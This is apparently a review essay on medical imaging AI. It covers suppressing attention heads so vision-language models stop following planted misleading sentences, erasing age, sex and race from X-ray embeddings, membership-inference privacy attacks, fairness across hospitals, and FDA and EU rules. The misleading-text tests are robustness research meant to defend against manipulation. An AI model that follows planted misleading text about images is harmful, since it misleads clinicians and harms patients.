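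The search on the VQA-RAD dataset selected six of the 1,152 heads in Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model. The table shows how often two models followed the misleading sentence on held-out VQA-RAD questions. The control is an equal number of random heads.

| Model and position of the sentence | No intervention | Random heads suppressed | Selected heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B, before the question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
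| Hulu-Med 4B, before the answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
| InternVL3.5 4B, before the question | 21.7% | 24.0% | 7.4% |
| InternVL3.5 4B, before the answer | 60.6% | 77.7% | 19.4% |

This experiment measures the model's answer itself, unlike the experiments on corner text, and the comparison with random heads shows that the improvement depends on which heads are removed. In Hulu-Med, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 88.4% when the correct answer was "yes" and from 46.8% to 94.4% when it was "no", so the model did not simply become more inclined to say "no".

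After Zhu and colleagues suppressed the heads, a linear probe could still detect from the activations that the text conflicted with the image. A second linear probe, which predicted whether the model would follow the text, became much less accurate. The heads therefore seem to affect how the model responds to the conflict rather than whether the model encodes it.

#### What the intervention costs

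The paper describes the harm to ordinary answers as negligible, citing how rarely the intervention turned a right answer into a wrong one. But that count covers only questions with a misleading sentence. On questions without one, Hulu-Med's accuracy fell from 100% to 96.4%. (It started at 100% because the team had selected questions that the model answered correctly, so it could only fall.)

It isn't clear whether suppressing the selected heads is better than suppressing random ones, because the paper reports two different accuracies for random heads with the same model and dataset, 94.9% in one table and 96.7% in another. For the second fault, the figures for random heads are 88.4% and 96.9%, compared with 90.7% for the selected ones.

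A hospital would also need to know how the model handles accurate text. Referral notes are usually right, and the selected heads may carry the influence of accurate notes too. If so, suppressing those heads would remove the influence of helpful notes along with that of misleading ones.

#### Getting the model to say "unknown"

For the second fault, the team blacked out the part of the image needed to answer the question and looked for attention heads whose suppression made "unknown" more likely. In Hulu-Med 4B, suppressing six heads raised the share of "unknown" answers on the SLAKE dataset from 37.9% to 65.2%, while suppressing random heads raised it to 45.5%. In InternVL3.5 4B, the share rose from 22.6% to 32.3%, a gain of only three answers across 31 test cases.

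The team also tried adding increasingly strong noise to the relevant region instead of blacking it out. The results make it doubtful that the heads help Hulu-Med judge whether it has enough evidence.

| Strength of noise | "Unknown" before | "Unknown" after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.8% | 35.5% | 33.6 points |
| 36 | 3.2% | 36.1% | 33.0 points |
| 48 | 7.1% | 40.5% | 33.4 points |
| 64 | 11.6% | 43.6% | 32.1 points |

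The increase is constant across noise levels, which looks more like a general shift towards "unknown" than the robustness Zhu and colleagues take it to show. If suppressing the heads made the model more sensitive to missing evidence, the increase should be larger when the noise is stronger. A general shift would also explain why the same intervention lowered accuracy on clear images by 9.3 points.

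#### Other datasets and real errors

The held-out questions are a weak test of whether the results extend to new patients, because the team split the data by example, and these datasets contain several questions about the same image. Transfer between datasets is a better test. Heads selected for misleading text on SLAKE reduced the rate at which Hulu-Med followed such text on VQA-RAD by 30.8 percentage points, about as much as heads selected on VQA-RAD itself did when the misleading sentence came before the question. Heads selected on VQA-RAD reduced the rate on SLAKE by 12.4 points. For InternVL3.5 4B, the reductions were 13.7 and 1.1 points, respectively.

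The heads for hidden evidence transferred less reliably between datasets. In Hulu-Med, heads found on SLAKE raised the share of "unknown" answers on another dataset by 21.6 points, but heads found on that dataset raised the share on SLAKE by only 4.6 points.

In one case involving misleading text, researchers located a few heads, predicted what suppressing them would do, and confirmed the change in answers on images from another source. But the team wrote the misleading sentences from a template, so the results show how to correct a model that someone has deliberately misled, and real notes may mislead it in other ways. A stronger test would use actual referrals in which the doctor's suspicion turned out to be wrong, and similar ones in which it was right. Suppressing the heads should correct the model's answers in the first group without making them worse in the second.

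## Do findings about a model's internals help in a hospital?

A hospital considering an effusion classifier wants to know how often it will miss effusions in the hospital's own patients. The hospital can find out most directly by running the model on several hundred local X-rays that radiologists have reread, then counting the errors separately for men and women, young and old patients, and patients with and without drains. This works even if the vendor reveals only the scores, and it measures the errors that harm patients.

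Defenders of internal tests reply that a local test covers only the patients in it. If nearly all the effusions in the sample come from wards where the patients already have drains, a classifier that relies on drains will do very well there and then fail in the emergency department, where hardly anyone has a drain yet. Changing the drain information inside the model and watching the effusion score move would give an early warning. It would also show the developer what to repair, which a count of missed effusions doesn't. This advantage is limited because somebody usually has to think of drains before either kind of test can detect the problem, and a hospital that had thought of them could include emergency patients in its local test.

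Local tests also need many patients. Suppose a model misses 20% of effusions in men and 25% in women. With 100 men and 100 women who have effusions, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 12 percentage points either way, so the hospital couldn't distinguish this gap from no gap. The hospital would need about 530 of each to narrow the interval to 5 points either way. An intervention compares the model's scores for the same X-ray with and without the change, so 100 X-rays may be enough to measure how much information about sex changes the score, but the hospital still wouldn't know how many errors this causes.

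### Erasing age, sex and race from X-ray embeddings

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested whether removing patient characteristics from a foundation model's embeddings makes the classifiers built on them fairer. They used CheXpert X-rays from 15,000 patients and trained small networks with one hidden layer on frozen embeddings from BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They then used LEACE to erase age, sex and race from the embeddings all at once, and trained new networks on what remained.

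They measured harm as underdiagnosis, the share of abnormal X-rays that the classifier labels "No Finding". For each age group, the gap is its underdiagnosis rate minus the rate for patients aged 60 to 80, the largest group.

| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
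| Black compared with White | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

Before erasure, the BiomedCLIP classifier wrongly labelled about 17 more of every 100 abnormal X-rays as healthy in patients under 40 than in those aged 60 to 80. Erasure removed about two thirds of this age gap and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. On RAD-DINO, it removed about a quarter of the age gap and lowered AUROC by 0.01. The 95% interval for the change in the racial gap on BiomedCLIP included zero.

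Age could cause such a gap by acting as a shortcut. If young patients in the training data are more often healthy, a classifier that can detect age from an X-ray may raise young patients' scores for "No Finding", which can push a sick young patient's X-ray over the threshold.

The smaller improvement on RAD-DINO also makes sense, because LEACE hides a characteristic only from linear classifiers, and the classifiers tested here had a hidden layer. After erasure, a nonlinear probe could still predict age from RAD-DINO with an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.561 from BiomedCLIP. Its AUROC for predicting sex from RAD-DINO barely fell, from 0.998 to 0.994.

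Several things limit what a hospital can conclude. The intervals come from only three repetitions, and Askari and Golnari did not run a control that erased random directions. A gap can also shrink because the classifier misses more illness in the comparison group, or because the threshold for "No Finding" has moved. For patients aged 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP gap went from −0.027 to +0.035, so a group that had been slightly better off became slightly worse off. Askari and Golnari also trained new classifiers after erasure, so the result applies much more to a team building a classifier than to a hospital with a finished one.

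#### Privacy

Askari and Golnari tested whether a model that encodes who a patient is also exposes that patient's data. They used membership inference, an attack that uses a model's scores to guess whether a patient's X-ray was in the training data. Erasure did not weaken the attack. With the RAD-DINO classifiers, its AUROC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. The attack also worked no better on patients whose age, sex or race was easier to read from the embedding. On CheXpert, all 72 correlations were between -0.035 and 0.035.

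The length of training mattered far more. A RAD-DINO classifier trained for 5 passes through the data had an attack AUROC of 0.694, and one trained for 30 passes had 0.907, although the two detected disease equally well (0.770). A developer trying to protect patients' privacy should therefore shorten the training rather than change the demographic directions.

#### A second dataset

On the NIH X-rays, the pair measured the original gaps but did not repeat the erasure. They describe the gaps as small and different from those on CheXpert, and decline to pool the two datasets. Some of the difference comes from the choice of comparison group. On the NIH data, this was patients aged 40 to 60, whose underdiagnosis rate was 0.057 to 0.098 higher than that of patients aged 60 to 80. The same comparison on CheXpert gives differences of 0.086 and 0.069, so the datasets look similar on this point. A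 hospital still couldn't assume that its own gaps match those in either dataset, or that erasure would reduce them by a similar amount.

#### Which test found the problem

Probes would have predicted the gaps between patient groups poorly here. Sex was the easiest characteristic to read from both models, yet the gaps between men and women stayed near zero throughout. RAD-DINO encoded age more strongly than BiomedCLIP (0.90 against 0.78), but its gap for young patients was smaller. Counting errors by group revealed the gap for young patients. Erasure then helped to reduce it and gave some evidence about its cause, but only a second count of errors could show whether the repair had worked.

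### Why corrections fail at the next hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, had earlier found a closer link between encoding and unfairness. They trained 3,456 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, the collection from Boston, with different training methods and settings, then probed each one's embeddings for age, sex and race. Classifiers that encoded a characteristic more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed illness. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that predict "No Finding" and 0.71 for race in effusion models. Like ShorT, this study compares different networks, so it can't show what any one of them uses.

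The problem in Boston was fairly easy to correct. Ordinary classifiers for an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between the miss rates of the youngest and oldest adults. Methods that hide age from the encoder, or that give extra weight to the group with the worst results, could close the gap at a similar AUROC. But fairer models were sometimes less well calibrated across groups, so a predicted probability of 30% could be about right for one group and too high for another.

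The team then tested the classifiers on X-rays from other hospitals. The most accurate models in Boston were usually among the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as well. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion across age groups, but −0.50 for pneumothorax across groups defined by both sex and race. In five of the 16 pairings of diagnosis and demographic grouping that the team tried, the fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

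The collections differ in ways that make this unsurprising:

| Share of X-rays | MIMIC-CXR, Boston | CheXpert, Stanford | NIH, Bethesda | PadChest, Alicante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With effusion | 20.0% | 38.6% | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| From patients over 80 | 15.1% | 16.0% | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| Taken from the front | 64.5% | 85.5% | 100% | 69.1% |

A correction equalises error rates between groups for one hospital's mix of patients and equipment. When that mix changes, error rates can change more for some groups than for others. Yang and colleagues moved a "No Finding" classifier from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford it classified sick men and sick women as healthy about equally often. In Boston that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points. The model itself had not changed, so a test of its internals at Stanford could have revealed this problem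 only if the testers had anticipated how Boston's X-rays would differ.

One result supports examining a model's internals when a developer has to choose between several accurate models without data from the hospital that will use them. Across 42 combinations of dataset, finding and characteristic, choosing the model that encoded the characteristic least gave smaller gaps at the new hospital, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The published p-values, one of them about $10^{-93}$, greatly overstate the certainty. No rank test on 42 results could produce a p-value that small, so they apparently come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of those results, and using more resamples would have made them even smaller.

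The rule is also only a substitute for local data. Yang and colleagues scored every choice of model against the ideal choice, the one with the fairest results at the new hospital. A hospital with enough well-labelled X-rays can approximate that ideal by testing the models on them.

Later work suggests why encoding a characteristic isn't always linked to unfairness. In experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Sharma, the drop in performance after removing a characteristic depended mainly on its association with the disease in the patients studied. That association varies between hospitals, so a measurement of linear use at one hospital may not apply at another.

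### What clinical data and vendors allow

Most public chest X-ray labels come from software that reads the radiologists' reports. A radiologist who is checking the position of a tube may not mention an effusion that everyone already knows about, and Askari and Golnari, for example, treated blank labels as negative. Suppose 20% of the X-rays labelled "no effusion" in intensive care actually show fluid. A perfect detector would rank fluid above no fluid every time, but it could only guess between two X-rays that both show fluid, so its measured AUROC would be

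$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$$

If the share among outpatients were 2%, the same detector would score 0.99 there. A team might then search inside the model for the cause of a difference that exists only in the labels. A local test that used the same labels would show the same false difference, so the rereading by radiologists is essential.

Some labels record what the hospital did, which may differ from what patients needed. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients need intensive care but is trained on records of who was admitted there. If the hospital has been turning away some patients who needed intensive care, the model learns to predict that similar patients don't need it. Local testing against the admission records would then count these biased predictions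 as correct. An intervention could reveal something that the local test would miss, for example that changing the model's internal representation of a patient's race changes the prediction.

Disease is also correlated with equipment and location. Patients too sick to travel to the X-ray department get portable X-rays at the bedside, so erasing the direction for portable X-rays would also remove signs of severe illness, as with drains and fluid. A team needs portable X-rays of healthy patients to separate the equipment from the illness, and hospitals take few of those. Drukker and colleagues warn that if the team leaves out portable X-rays instead, the remaining data no longer represent the sickest patients.

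The number of patients shrinks quickly when a team matches them. Sharma was left with 79 pairs of eyes in one collection after matching on age alone. A hospital that wanted to match on age, sex, scanner, ward and the amount of fluid might have a handful. Edited X-rays can supply more pairs, but the hospital has to check the editing tool too.

Small lesions are also hard to isolate. If each patch of a vision transformer covers a square centimetre, a nodule 6 mm across fills only about 28% of one patch, so patching that token also replaces the rib or blood vessel beside the nodule. The nodule's signal may also disappear before the final embedding, as it did in the experiments by Muthyala and colleagues. In that case, a null result at the embedding wouldn't show whether the model can find nodules by another route, and a hospital shouldn't take it as reassurance.

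Activation patching takes more computation on CT and MRI scans because they are three-dimensional. A CT scan of 512 × 512 × 304 voxels, cut into cubes of 16 voxels a side, gives 32 × 32 × 19 = 19,456 tokens, about 14 times as many as RAD-DINO has for an X-ray. Patching each token separately in 12 layers would take more than 230,000 runs for one pair of scans. Researchers would have to patch whole regions, such as a lobe of the lung, which would hide the small lesions that are a reason for ordering a CT. A matched pair is also harder to make, since an edit has to look right in every slice.

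Hospitals can rarely probe or patch a model themselves, because a commercial product may give them only its output. Barbosa and colleagues describe fracture detectors that mark each suspected lesion with a box and name its type. A hospital with such a product can cover parts of the image, edit it, and compare error rates between groups, but it can't train a probe or patch an attention head. The vendor would have to run those tests or give an outside laboratory access to the weights. A hospital has more power to ask for this before signing the contract than afterwards.

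Finally, vendors update their models. A probe's weights apply to one version's activations, and retraining can change what each activation means. Some findings may survive an update, as when the attention head that Muhumuza and Kalenzi found attending to corner text kept doing so after they fine-tuned the network on 200 X-rays. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether other properties have changed, since the two RAD-DINO classifiers had equal AUROCs and very different privacy risks. The hospital therefore needs to know which version an audit covered and to repeat at least the audit's most important tests after each update. It also needs to recheck local error rates even if the model stays the same, because scanners, patients and treatment change.

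### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews imaging software as a medical device. Its most relevant document is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing the guidance a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even the final version's recommendations won't bind manufacturers.

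Under the draft, manufacturers should describe the device's inputs and outputs, its intended users, and how the output fits into clinical work. The label should give the source of the development data, the number of cases and the patients' demographics. It should also include a "high level description of the methods and architecture" of the network. The draft gives heatmaps as an example of a display that users might be able to turn on or off. Neither the description of the network nor the recommended device description calls for a probe, an erasure experiment or a patching result. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the draft as emphasizing explainability, with people beyond the immediate users understanding the device's logic. A manufacturer could therefore submit evidence about the network's internals, but would not have to.

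The draft has separate sections on validating performance and monitoring it after sale. It also encourages evidence on whether a device benefits groups such as men and women or young and old patients to a similar degree. These parts are much closer to the local-testing view. In 2024, Yang and colleagues had criticised the FDA for not requiring validation at outside hospitals and for relying on the manufacturer's own assessment. They had also called for continuous monitoring of each group's results.

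In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, such as models that write reports, and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor says the agency plans to draft guidance on them during the same fiscal year.

According to Barbosa and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to give hospitals enough information to interpret the output, understand its limits and oversee it. The Act similarly doesn't prescribe saliency maps or any other specific technique. A vendor could use either an intervention or error rates to support a statement about its model's limits, such as "less reliable in patients with chest drains".

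Those duties do not apply yet. The EU reached a deal in spring 2026 to delay them and remove overlaps with other laws (Wery, 2026, *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*), and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*). The new starting dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, so it should be the one for imaging devices.

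Even that could change, because the EU is also revising its medical device law. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies, warns that the revision could take medical devices out of the AI Act's scope. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on the revision in December. A vendor planning for Europe therefore can't yet be sure which transparency rules its product will have to meet.

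### Whether doctors would decide differently

Findings about a model's internals could be correct and still make no difference to patients. Kim and colleagues, Sharma, Askari and Golnari, and the CRAFT team all measured how an intervention changed a model's output or accuracy. None tested whether doctors made better decisions when given the findings.

The closest evidence is about saliency maps and AI output, not findings about a model's internals. The three radiologists who read CT images faster and more accurately with Grad-CAM were shown where to look, which is very different from being told that a model relies on drains. Barbosa and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance cut report-writing time from 573 to 435 seconds, but that was an effect of the AI's output, not of an explanation. They also list overloading and misleading doctors among the risks of explanations.

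Warning doctors that a model relies on a shortcut could easily do harm. Suppose a model predicts an effusion in 100 patients with chest drains and is right about 70 of them. A doctor who always accepts the prediction is wrong 30 times, while one who always rejects it because the model relies on drains is wrong 70 times. The warning helps only if it makes doctors check the image again and they can recognise the fluid themselves.

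A trial could test this by randomly assigning radiologists to read the same X-rays with the model's score alone, with the score and a saliency map, or with the score and a one-sentence warning about the drain. The X-rays would need to include drains with and without fluid, and fluid without a drain. The trial should count missed effusions and false alarms separately, since the warning might reduce one and increase the other.

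Findings about a model's internals may, however, be more useful to developers and hospitals than to radiologists. A developer can retrain a model that relies on drains, and a hospital can decline to buy it or keep it out of the emergency department, but a busy radiologist can do little except distrust it. Running the trial on development teams might therefore be more useful. Half the teams would receive only the error rates for each group of patients, and the other half would also receive the results of probes and interventions. Each team would repair the same faulty model in the same fixed time, and the trial would compare the repaired models' errors on new patients from hospitals that had supplied none of the data.
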